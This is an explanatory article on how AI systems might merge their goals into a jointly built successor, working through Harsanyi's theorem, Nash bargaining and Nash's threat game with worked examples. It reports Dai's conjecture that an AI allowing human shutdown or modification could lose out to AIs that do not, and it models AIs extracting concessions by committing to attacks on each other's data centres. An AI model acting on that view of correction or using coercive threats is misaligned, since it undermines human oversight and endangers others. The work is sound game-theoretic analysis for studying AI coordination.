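# Threats and bargaining weights when AI systems merge their goals

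## What it means for AI systems to merge their goals

Two or more AI systems with different goals merge when they jointly build one successor, hand their resources to it, and design it to pursue a weighted mix of those goals. The idea comes from research on how AI systems might cooperate, and most of its mathematics comes from welfare theory and bargaining theory, which economists use to study similar questions about people, firms and states. Merging lets capable systems avoid a fight that would destroy things both could have used, but they first have to agree on how much each goal will count.

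Economists describe a goal with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to make as high as possible on average. If one system has the utility function u₁ and the other has u₂, their successor maximises the expected value of

w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The larger w₁ is relative to w₂, the more of u₂ the successor will give up for a small gain in u₁. Each party wants a larger weight for its own function, and it may try to get one by threatening to leave the other side worse off if talks fail.

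### The scenario

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an early definition in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list in which two AIs merge by building a third that optimises a function they have agreed on. He compared them with two corporations. Corporations that trade pay for bargaining, for enforcing contracts, and for deals missed because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the ongoing expense of making managers and staff serve the owners' interests. AIs that merge would avoid agency costs too. Each has to verify only once, during construction, that the new system will optimise the agreed function, which Dai thought much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could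 each adopt the common function instead, though he noted that this process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left for them to trust.

*Values handshakes*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two meet and go to war, either could be destroyed. The winner would have spent resources on weapons that it could have used for its goal, and it might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy.

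In the procedure proponents usually describe, the AIs bargain over the successor's design, build it in a place that both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down. Sceptics have questioned the last stage, since each side gains if it stays on while the other shuts down. The parties can address this by arranging the transfer so that any deviation helps the opposing side. If that works, it solves the problem of enforcing a deal but not the problem of choosing one, which some of the idea's own supporters consider harder.

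Eleven years later, Dai (2019) argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and at greater scale than humans can, for example by merging. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live among far more capable machines much as retirees live in a law-abiding country, provided the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai thought AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep peace, so working to preserve human legal institutions for the AI era would likely be futile. He added that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that does not, and might therefore lose out to rivals. Dai offered all this as conjecture.

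No public report up to early October 2026 describes AI systems that have bargained over weights and built a joint successor. The nearest cases are fictional, and some are not mergers. In one, a reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an enforcing AI would limit one rival to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and leave the rest to human institutions. Under such a treaty, each AI keeps its own goal and pursues it with its own share. A merged successor could also divide resources this way, or it could put each resource to whichever use most increases the weighted sum of the original AIs' goals.

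There are doubts about cooperation of either kind. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds it implausible that an American AI would cooperate with the Chinese company DeepCent, as it does in a forecast written as a story, given the imbalance of power and the friction of negotiating. The friction is a real obstacle, but the imbalance is a weaker one, because a stronger party that would still lose something by fighting has a reason to offer terms, even poor ones.

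### Whether AI systems have utility functions to merge

Critics of the scenario object that real AI systems have no explicit utility function. They are neural networks, and nobody can look inside one and read off a score for each outcome. Even if a system behaves as though it were maximising something, its goal may be encoded in a form that is hard to extract. On this view, talking about AIs combining their utility functions makes little more sense than talking about humans combining theirs.

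Bargaining theory applies to any AI system that chooses consistently, even if the system doesn't store its goals explicitly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some function. The agent need not store that function anywhere. The lack of a stored function is still a problem for whoever builds the merged successor, because the builder needs something to copy.

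Proponents reply that the parties could merge their goals without writing down a formula, by isolating the parts of the two networks that encode their values and optimising the successor for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Where those parts are too entangled to separate, proponents expect systems with separable values to win out in the long run, because such systems could merge and gain from it. A system that keeps improving itself would also have reason to make its values explicit, since explicit values drift less and are harder for others to manipulate. The most modest reply does not assume utility functions at all. It holds that two AIs could still negotiate over a successor whose values are some compromise between theirs, and do so more easily than humans could.

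Some critics also doubt that merging would be easy. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise and escape punishment more easily than a human, and AIs could differ from one another in their goals and ways of thinking far more than people do. Others expect coordination to improve gradually, in line with past trends.

The modest reply is the hardest to dispute. But if a system's preferences are inconsistent, it has no utility function to multiply by a weight. "Weight" then only loosely describes how far the compromise leans to one side, and the theorems below hold at best approximately. The parties still have an incentive to push for better terms, since that requires only that they care about what happens if talks fail.

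### Harsanyi's theorem and what it leaves open

The case for a weighted sum, as opposed to some other mixture, rests on a result by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was concerned with how a society should judge outcomes for its members, and the successor AI takes the place of the society. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three conditions:

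- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The preferences of the social observer, who judges on behalf of everyone, satisfy them too.
- The observer respects unanimity, known as the Pareto principle. If all individuals are indifferent between two options, so is the observer, and if at least one prefers the first option and none prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

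The observer's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, with positive weights, plus a constant that affects no choice. A consistent successor with any other form of utility function would contradict at least one judgement that both its makers share.

Critch, a mathematician who has worked on merged agents, illustrates the role of the weights with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The robot can give Alice and Bob utilities of (30, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 30), and by choosing among these at random it can achieve any average of them. The Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain without the other losing, consists of two line segments that meet at (20, 20).

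Suppose the robot maximises the weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake. If it is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake. At exactly two thirds, both options score 20, so the robot could do either. A change in the weights can therefore leave the parties' shares unchanged, and on a straight stretch of the frontier the shares can vary while the weights stay the same.

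Every pair of positive weights satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, so the conditions don't determine which pair to use. They require the successor to be on the frontier, but not at any particular point. If a weight of zero is allowed, even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is on the frontier. Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that different observers would use different weights, and he thought that whether weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information there is about the individuals.

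The weights also have no meaning until someone fixes the scales of the utility functions. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, just as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose Alice multiplies her utilities by ten and reports them as 300, 200 and 0. Her preferences have not changed, but with equal weights the robot now scores the whole cake for Alice at 150 and the even split at 110, so Bob gets nothing. To restore the old behaviour, the parties would have to divide her weight by ten. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* gives the standard criticism of Harsanyi's result, which is that the weights cannot be separated from the utilities. Equal weights therefore do not guarantee equal treatment. Some economists rescale each function to run from 0 to 1, which makes the weights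 definite, but this convention is an extra assumption that a party could refuse.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem uses lotteries with known probabilities, so everyone in it holds the same beliefs. The result does not hold without that condition. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two individuals have different utility functions and different subjective probabilities, no observer who also maximises expected utility can respect all their unanimous preferences. Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason using a world with two possible states. The observer's expected utility has two terms, one per state, while the weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities has four, one for each individual in each state. The two expressions can agree on every choice only if the individuals have the same probabilities or the same utility function, or if one of them has a weight of zero.

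Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a jointly built machine should do in that case, using the same cake. Before the robot acts, its camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. Both prefer this to half a cake each, which is worth 20. Every robot with fixed weights is strictly worse than this one for at least one of them.

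Critch's theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, at each step, it maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. Each party's expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs, and its weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability those beliefs had assigned to what the machine has observed so far. If Alice and Bob each start at one half and the camera shows red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her weight is now nine times his, so she gets the cake. The machine in effect settles a bet between them, with control over its future behaviour as the stake. Desai, Critch and Russell published a version of the proof in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and implemented a simple agent to examine this behaviour in a small environment.

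The result corrects Dai's 2008 message, which proposed in passing that the successor should average the two AIs' probabilities as well as their utilities. In the cake example, averaging the probabilities makes red and green equally likely. The robot keeps equal weights and so splits the cake, which gives each party 20 when each could have expected 27.

How much this matters for AI systems depends on whether they would still disagree about facts after talking. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. Some proponents of merging expect capable AIs to pool their information until they differ only in values. Harsanyi's formula, with constant weights, would then apply as a special case. But a party whose information would help it in a war may lose that advantage by sharing the information, so it isn't safe to assume complete pooling.

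### The disagreement point and Nash's solution

Critch also notes that his theorem does not account for what each player could get without a deal. If Alice could get 25 on her own, she would refuse an even split worth 20 to her, even though that split is on the Pareto frontier. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties receive if they reach no agreement, and it rules out part of the frontier before fairness is considered.

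The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among the deals that remain. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's tastes. He set both utilities to zero at the point of no cooperation and left the units of measurement free, so that the answer could not depend on them. He then imposed three assumptions, in plain words these:

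- **Efficiency.** The parties do not settle on a deal if another one would be better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- **Independence of unused options.** If they would agree on a certain deal, they would still agree on it after some of the other possible deals had dropped out.

The only rule that meets these requirements is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, we rescale both utilities so that this deal becomes the point (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of such a deal with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Next, we enlarge the set of options to a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the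 only possible answer within the square. By the third assumption, it is still the answer when we remove the added options.

Maximizing the product of the parties' gains works because the result doesn't depend on the units. Doubling one party's numbers doubles every product, so the same deal still has the highest one. Sums lack this property and can favor a different deal, as a barter example in Nash's paper shows. Bill and Jack own nine objects and have no money. By Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities listed, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill keeps the ball, the gains are 14 and 4, so the sum rises from 17 to 18 while the product falls to 56. A successor with equal weights would therefore leave the ball with Bill. To reproduce Nash's deal on these scales, it would have to weight Jack's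 utility between two and three times as heavily as Bill's. A bargaining solution thus implies weights, and these depend on the disagreement point because gains are measured from there.

Symmetry is the assumption most open to dispute, because it assumes the parties are equally skilled at bargaining. For AI systems that could harm each other, another of Nash's restrictions matters more. He considers only situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the payoffs from failed talks are fixed in advance and neither party can deliberately worsen them. Nash dropped this restriction three years later.

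## How the outcome of failed talks sets the weights

Once two AI systems have chosen a deal by Nash's rule, they need the weights that make their successor carry it out. They can calculate these weights from the deal and the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they would get if talks failed. We assume for now that these payoffs are fixed.

### From gains to weights

With d₁ and d₂ as the parties' disagreement payoffs, Nash's rule maximises

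(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Suppose the parties move a tiny distance along the frontier from the Nash deal, so that party 1 loses a small amount a and party 2 gains a small amount b. The Nash product changes by b(u₁ − d₁) − a(u₂ − d₂), ignoring the much smaller term ab. This change must be zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would raise the product. So b/a equals (u₂ − d₂)/(u₁ − d₁).

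The same move changes the weighted sum w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ by b·w₂ − a·w₁. At the maximum of the sum this is zero too, so b/a equals w₁/w₂. The two maxima therefore fall at the same point when

w₁/w₂ = (u₂ − d₂)/(u₁ − d₁)

Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that party's gain. If the weights add up to 1, party 1's weight is party 2's gain divided by the sum of both gains. The parties can randomise between deals, so the frontier never bends inwards and checking small moves is enough. Rachmilevitch, in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023), gives the equivalent condition for two people dividing a pie, which is that the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both at the Nash division.

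A party's gain is also what it would lose by walking away, so the party with less to lose gets the larger weight. The formula corrects for units, because rescaling a party's utilities rescales its gain by the same factor. In Nash's barter example, Jack's weight is 12/5, or 2.4, times Bill's.

When each party's utility is multiplied by its weight, the Nash deal has the highest total and also splits the gains evenly. Rachmilevitch credits this result to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1969 that no other rule independent of units has both properties. *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a proof that works for any number of people. It rescales everyone's utility so that each person gains 1 at the Nash deal, which has the highest product of gains. If some other option had a higher total, a lottery that gave a small chance of that option and otherwise the Nash deal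 would raise the total slightly. Near 1, the logarithm of a gain rises at the same rate as the gain, so the lottery would also raise the sum of the logarithms and therefore the product, which is impossible because the product is already as high as it can be. Since no option has a higher total, none can give everyone more than 1.

A party could thus call any Nash deal equal treatment. But the utility scales that make the deal equal depend on the disagreement point, so a party that worsens the other's fallback also changes what counts as equal.

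An alternative is to put the utility functions on a common scale first, for instance by giving each the same variance across the possible outcomes, and then add them up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies agents who cooperate without being able to communicate, shows that this method can leave a party worse off than having no deal. In its example, two players each choose between two actions, and both get 0 if each does what is best for themselves. Their utilities over the four combinations of actions have the same variance, so the method gives them equal weights. The highest total is then 2, from an outcome worth −1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, so player 1 would do better to refuse. Rescaling each function to run from 0 to 1 selects the same outcome, because both functions span four units.

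Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the deal first and working out the weights afterwards. Every deal on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, and where the frontier is smooth, only one ratio of weights fits each deal. The parties can't use the formula in place of bargaining, because they don't know their gains until they have chosen a deal.

### An example on a curved frontier

Suppose the parties can reach any pair of utilities inside a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The Pareto frontier is the upper right quarter of the circle, where u₁² + u₂² = 1. If both get 0 without a deal, the Nash solution gives each about 0.707, and the weights are 0.50 and 0.50.

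Now suppose that failed talks would leave party 2 at −0.5 and party 1 still at 0. The deal that maximises u₁(u₂ + 0.5) is about (0.805, 0.593). Party 1 gains 0.805 and party 2 gains 1.093, so party 1's weight is 1.093 / 1.898, or about 0.576, and party 2's is about 0.424. Party 1 has the larger weight even though its own fallback hasn't improved. Party 2 gains more only because it starts from a worse position, and it ends up with less than the 0.707 it had before.

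The size of the shift depends on the bargaining rule. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main rival to Nash's rule. Their rule selects the point on the frontier where both parties get the same fraction of their best possible gains. A party's best possible gain is the most it could get above its disagreement payoff without pushing the other party below its own disagreement payoff. In the example, the best possible gains are 1 for party 1 and 1.5 for party 2, and the rule selects about (0.764, 0.646), where each party gets 76% of its best possible gain.

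The formula based on gains applies only to Nash's rule, but the slope of the frontier gives the weights for any deal. On this circle, the weights that pick out a point are proportional to its two coordinates, so party 1's weight under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is 0.764/(0.764 + 0.646), or about 0.542. The shift is smaller than under Nash's rule because a worse fallback for party 2 also raises party 2's best possible gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives a party more when its best possible gain is larger.

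A third rule simply gives both parties the same gain. Rachmilevitch calls it egalitarian and shows that, for two people dividing a pie, the Nash deal always lies between the egalitarian one and the one with the highest plain sum. The circle example has the same order:

| Rule, with d = (0, −0.5) | Party 1's utility | Party 2's utility | Party 1's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plain sum | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
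| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.764 | 0.646 | 0.542 |
| Nash | 0.805 | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Equal gains | 0.911 | 0.411 | 0.689 |

Maximizing the unweighted sum of utilities ignores the disagreement point. Like the equal-gains rule, it also requires the parties to agree beforehand on how to scale their utilities, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not.

Treutlein thinks agents are more likely to converge on Nash's rule, partly because it follows from plausible assumptions and partly because models of bargaining lead to it. In the best-known model, the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small chance that talks break down for good. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash deal. Treutlein also objects that when two of three parties have the same utility function, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives their shared goal only half of a surplus, as if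 one party held it. Nash's rule would give it two thirds. But where an AI system can easily copy itself, Nash's rule would reward it for doing so.

Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill is optional. Without it, the parties maximise a product in which each party's gain is raised to a power representing its bargaining strength, and each party's weight is proportional to that power divided by its gain. In haggling models, this strength can come from patience, since a party in more of a hurry has a weaker position. The disagreement point still affects the weights in the same way, but differences in bargaining strength can also make them unequal.

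### When shares move and weights do not

The frontier is a straight line when utility can pass between the parties one for one. This is the case of transferable utility, and the frontier is then u₁ + u₂ = S, where S is the total available. The Nash deal gives party 1

u₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2

Each party receives its disagreement payoff, and the two split the rest equally. With S = 1 and nothing for either side without a deal, each gets 0.5. If party 2's disagreement payoff drops to −0.5, party 1 gets 0.75 and party 2 gets 0.25. Each unit party 2 would lose if talks failed shifts half a unit from party 2 to party 1. Party 2's share halves, but its weight stays at 0.50 because the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs are equal in both cases.

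The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer if the line extends at least as far as both disagreement payoffs, as it does when people divide a sum of money.

Frontiers are often straight because the parties can pay each other. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, has an example in which Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take every token and give her half of the $1 billion.

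These two deals imply very different weights when measured in dollars. Without payments, a successor that treats the 50–50 split as optimal must value a dollar for Alice as much as a billion dollars for Bob. With payments, it values a dollar for either of them equally. The weights therefore depend on which deals are possible as well as on the disagreement point. One reader objected that splitting the money equally gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The essay's author replied that both parties are equally necessary for the surplus because it requires both to agree.

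Two AI systems would face a straight frontier even without money if each one's utility rose in proportion to the resources it controlled. If each extra unit of resources were worth less than the last, the frontier would curve, and a worse fallback would affect both weights and shares.

In Critch's cake example, a better fallback can change the weights without changing the shares, because the frontier has a corner at the even split, (20, 20). Suppose Bob gets 0 without a deal and Alice's fallback rises from 0 to 10. The Nash deal remains the even split, but Alice's weight under the formula rises from one half to two thirds. As her fallback rises from 10 to 30, the deal moves along the straight segment towards (30, 0) and her weight stays at two thirds. With a fallback of 20, for instance, the deal is (25, 10).

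### Lotteries over weights

On a straight frontier, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of its makers' utilities has no reason to choose the point they agreed on. If the weights are equal, every point on the line scores the same, and if they are even slightly unequal, the successor gives everything to one party. To reach the deal (0.75, 0.25), its makers have to add something to the weighted sum.

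If utility is proportional to resources, the parties can design the successor to reserve three quarters of the resources for u₁ and a quarter for u₂. Alternatively, they could use a lottery, building a successor that has a 75% chance of serving only u₁ and a 25% chance of serving only u₂, which gives them expected utilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

Some supporters of merging have turned this into a general proposal. The parties bargain over a probability distribution of weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build the successor with that set. In the cake example, they can reach (25, 10) with an equal chance of drawing equal weights or a weight for Alice above two thirds. The successor then produces (20, 20) or (30, 0), which average to (25, 10).

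An earlier version of the proposal added a tie-breaking rule, under which a successor might maximise u₁ + u₂ and, among outcomes that tie for the highest sum, choose the best for u₁. A critic pointed out that if the frontier consists only of straight pieces, lotteries between its corners already reach every point on it. The proposer replied that a frontier can also curve smoothly into a straight piece, with no corner where they meet, but accepted that this hardly matters when the options are finite.

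A lottery settles the problem only if the parties cannot back out after the draw. Both may prefer the lottery to no deal, but the loser can end up with less than its disagreement payoff and would then want to return to the fight the merger was meant to avoid. The essay on side payments also suggests letting parties compensate each other by transferring weight. On a straight frontier this would be too crude, because even the smallest transfer away from equal weights moves the whole outcome to one side.

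### How strongly people respond to disagreement payoffs

Economists have tested the straight-frontier formula by having people bargain over money. The formula predicts that your share rises by 50p if your own disagreement payoff rises by £1, and falls by 50p if the other person's rises by £1. The sizes of these two effects add up to £1. This is still true when a stronger bargainer gets more of the surplus, so differences in bargaining skill cannot explain a total below £1.

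In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had subjects bargain with changing opponents. Each round, they drew the disagreement payoffs at random, between 5% and 45% of the total, and told both people what they were. Some subjects played Nash's demand game, in which both people name an amount at the same time and get it if the two amounts fit within the total. Otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs. Others exchanged offers freely until time ran out. The combined effect was about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 with free offers. It remained well below 1 in later rounds and under moderate changes to the stakes. Risk aversion did not account for the gap, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs did.

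A possible explanation is that subjects hesitated to use an advantage they had received by luck. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs. Before dividing £10, each person spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15p per string. One member of each pair had shorter strings. In just under a quarter of the pairs, this person earned more than £5, so an even split would have cost them money. The combined effects were:

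| | Simultaneous demands | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person had more than half the sum as a fallback | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One person did | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The researchers could rule out the predicted value of 1 for every estimate except the 0.82. When neither person had a fallback worth more than half the sum, even splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% with free offers, but only 5% and 8% when one did. People seem drawn to half the sum as an obvious place to settle, especially when they must name demands without consulting each other, and they use their position more fully once an even split would leave one of them with less than their fallback.

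Earning the advantage seems to matter less. *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?* (Feltovich, 2019) compared earned and assigned disagreement payoffs. Anbarci and Feltovich summarise a 2017 working paper on this comparison as finding a small but significant increase in responsiveness when people had earned their position. They also describe earlier experiments with varied results. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found that people responded 48% to 88% as much as predicted, depending on the measure. When Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) had people bargain face to face, some accepted even splits that gave them less than they would have had without a deal.

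These experiments support the direction of the effect much better than its size. The pull of an even split might be weaker between AI systems with unrelated goals, because they have no common sum to halve, but it could be just as strong if they divide resources directly. In both of Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, the disagreement payoffs were fixed before bargaining began, and neither bargainer could lower the other's.

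## Nash's threat game, solved step by step

An AI system that could damage another's resources could lower the other's disagreement payoff, for example by committing to attack if the other refuses its terms for a merger. Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to cover such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. He considered two individuals whose interests only partly conflict, and who can discuss the situation and make an enforceable agreement. His model includes only how much each party likes the result of every combination of choices, so it can describe AI systems as easily as people.

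### Threats first, bargaining second

The economists Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's threat game as having two stages:

1. Each party independently commits to a threat strategy, the action it will take if talks fail. The payoffs that the two threats would produce together become the disagreement point.
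2. The parties receive the deal that Nash's rule selects from that point.

The second stage always ends in a deal, so in this model nobody carries out a threat. Threats matter only because they change the point from which the rule measures gains.

The model assumes that a party can bind itself to a threat. Whether an AI system could make such a commitment believable is a separate question. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, Harsanyi explained that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in cooperative games but not in non-cooperative ones. The threat game combines features of both, because each party chooses its threat alone but cannot take it back.

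A threat can include a random choice. Suppose AI 2 can attack one of AI 1's two data centres, AI 1 can guard only one of them, and utility can pass between the parties one for one. A deal is worth 10 in total. Without a deal, AI 2 gets 2, and AI 1 gets 2 if it guards the data centre that AI 2 attacks and −2 if it guards the other. If AI 2 always attacked the same target, AI 1 would guard it, and they would split the 10 equally. AI 2 does better by committing to choose its target by coin toss. AI 1 can then do no better than toss a coin too, so its average disagreement payoff falls to 0, and the deal becomes 4 for AI 1 and 6 for AI 2. In the threat game, each such plan, with its probabilities, is a single threat.

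Nash gave two arguments for his solution. One starts from assumptions about what any solution should be like, and the other from a model of how the parties negotiate. Nash (1950), a RAND Corporation paper with the same title, had already announced both arguments three years earlier. In the negotiation model, the parties commit to their threats and then simultaneously name the payoffs they want. If some available deal gives both parties what they named, they get those payoffs. Otherwise, they get the payoffs at the disagreement point.

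Many pairs of demands are equilibria of this game, because if one party claims its part of an efficient deal, the other can do no better than claim the rest. To choose among them, Nash made the limit of what is available slightly uncertain, so that a demand just above it might still succeed. A party with a large gain at stake has more to lose by asking for too much, which restrains its demand. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, only the deal with the highest product of gains remains. Nash accepted that no such model could include every device bargainers use, and thought that this argument and his derivation from axioms helped to justify each other.

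### A game with six outcomes

Treutlein gives an example small enough to solve by hand. AI 1 chooses a row and AI 2 chooses a column. The first number in each cell is AI 1's payoff and the second is AI 2's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without column 3, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. We can think of row 1 and column 1 as cooperating, row 2 and column 2 as each party pursuing its own goal, and column 3 as an attack by AI 2. If AI 1 plays row 2, switching from column 2 to column 3 lowers AI 2's payoff by one unit and AI 1's by six.

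If the AIs can make neither agreements nor threats, AI 1 plays row 2, which is better for it in every column, and AI 2 plays column 2, which is better for it in both rows. This pair of strategies gives payoffs of (3, 3) and is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither AI can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The Pareto frontier consists of two straight segments, one from (2, 5) to (4, 4) and one from (4, 4) to (5, 2). If the AIs bargain from (3, 3), Nash's rule selects (4, 4). Each gains 1, so the weight formula gives them weights of 1:1.

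Now suppose that before bargaining, each AI commits to a threat, one choosing a row and the other a column. The next table shows the deal that Nash's rule selects for each pair of threats. If carrying out the threats would lead to a point on the frontier, no deal can improve on it for both AIs, so the outcome stays there.

| | AI 2 threatens column 1 | AI 2 threatens column 2 | AI 2 threatens column 3 |
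|---|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 threatens row 1** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **AI 1 threatens row 2** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 | 2.5, 4.75 |

AI 1 threatens row 2 because it does better with that row whatever AI 2 threatens. Against row 2, AI 2 ends up with 2, 4 or 4.75 depending on its threat, so it threatens column 3. The disagreement point is then (−3, 2). The rule maximises (u₁ + 3)(u₂ − 2) along the stretch of frontier where u₁ + 2u₂ = 12, which gives (2.5, 4.75). AI 1 gains 5.5 and AI 2 gains 2.75, so the weights are 1:2. Treutlein reports the result as (5.5, 2.75) because he measures it from the disagreement point.

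AI 1 ends up with less than the 3 it would have received with no threats and no deal. It still accepts, because refusing would leave it with −3. It had no way to secure the 3, which depended on AI 2 choosing column 2. The most AI 1 can guarantee itself is −3, by playing row 2.

AI 1 also has no useful threat. If it answered column 3 with row 1, it would lose another unit and AI 2 would still get 2. AI 2 would prefer not to carry out its own threat, since column 3 gives it 2 and column 2 would give it 3. The threat changes the deal only because AI 2 is bound to it.

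### Why the threat stage has a single solution

The second stage always leads to the Pareto frontier, where one party can gain only if the other loses. The parties therefore have directly opposed interests when they choose threats, even if many outcomes of the original game would be good for both. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive. In the table of deals, AI 1's ranking of the cells from best to worst is the reverse of AI 2's.

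Many strictly competitive games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In the threat game, each random plan already counts as one threat, and Nash proved that the parties don't need to randomise further. This is because each deal on a smooth or straight part of the frontier has a line of disagreement points that lead to it. The line extends down and to the left from the deal and is as steep as the frontier at that point. Disagreement points below the line lead to deals that are better for party 1, and points above it lead to deals that are better for party 2.

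Because the boundary between better and worse is a straight line, a random mixture of two threats is never worse for a party than the worse of the two. Any random mixture of two best replies to a given threat is therefore also a best reply. Small changes in the threats cause only small changes in the deal. Under these conditions, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one pair of threats that are best replies to each other.

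In the example, the line from (2.5, 4.75) has a slope of 1/2 and passes through (−3, 2). If AI 1 keeps to row 2, AI 2's other threats lead to (5, 2) and (3, 3). Both points, and every mixture that includes either of them, are below the line, so AI 2 cannot improve its deal. If AI 2 keeps to column 3, AI 1's only other threat leads to (−4, 2), which is above the line and so worse for AI 1.

The proof that the payoffs are unique uses only the fact that the parties' interests are opposed. Suppose the threat pairs (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are both equilibria, and consider what happens if party 1 uses a₁ and party 2 uses b₂.

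- Party 2 cannot gain by switching from a₂ to b₂, so party 1 gets at least as much from this combination as from (a₁, a₂).
- Party 1 cannot gain by switching from b₁ to a₁, so it gets no more from the combination than from (b₁, b₂).

So (b₁, b₂) is worth at least as much to party 1 as (a₁, a₂). Swapping the two equilibria in the argument shows the reverse, so they are worth the same. The combination of a₁ and b₂ gives these payoffs too, so neither party has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. Ordinary games with several equilibria often lack this property.

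Equilibrium threats also have what Harsanyi called maximin and minimax properties, which means that a party using its equilibrium threat gets at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the other threatens. Row 2 guarantees AI 1 at least 2.5, and column 3 guarantees AI 2 at least 4.75. Whichever AI announces its threat first, AI 1 still chooses row 2 and AI 2 still chooses column 3. This holds only if Nash's rule settles the second stage. If a party could also commit to a demand, moving first might help.

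### Two assumptions about restricting threats

Nash's other argument for the solution starts from general assumptions. He kept versions of the ones he had used for fixed disagreement points and added two about the sets of threats available to the parties. In Treutlein's statement of them, the value of a game to a party is the payoff that the solution assigns to it:

- **Fewer threats are no advantage.** Removing some of a party's threats cannot raise the value of the game to that party.
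- **Single threats can stand in for the whole set.** There is some way to restrict both parties to one threat each without raising the value of the game to party 1. There is also a way to do this without raising its value to party 2.

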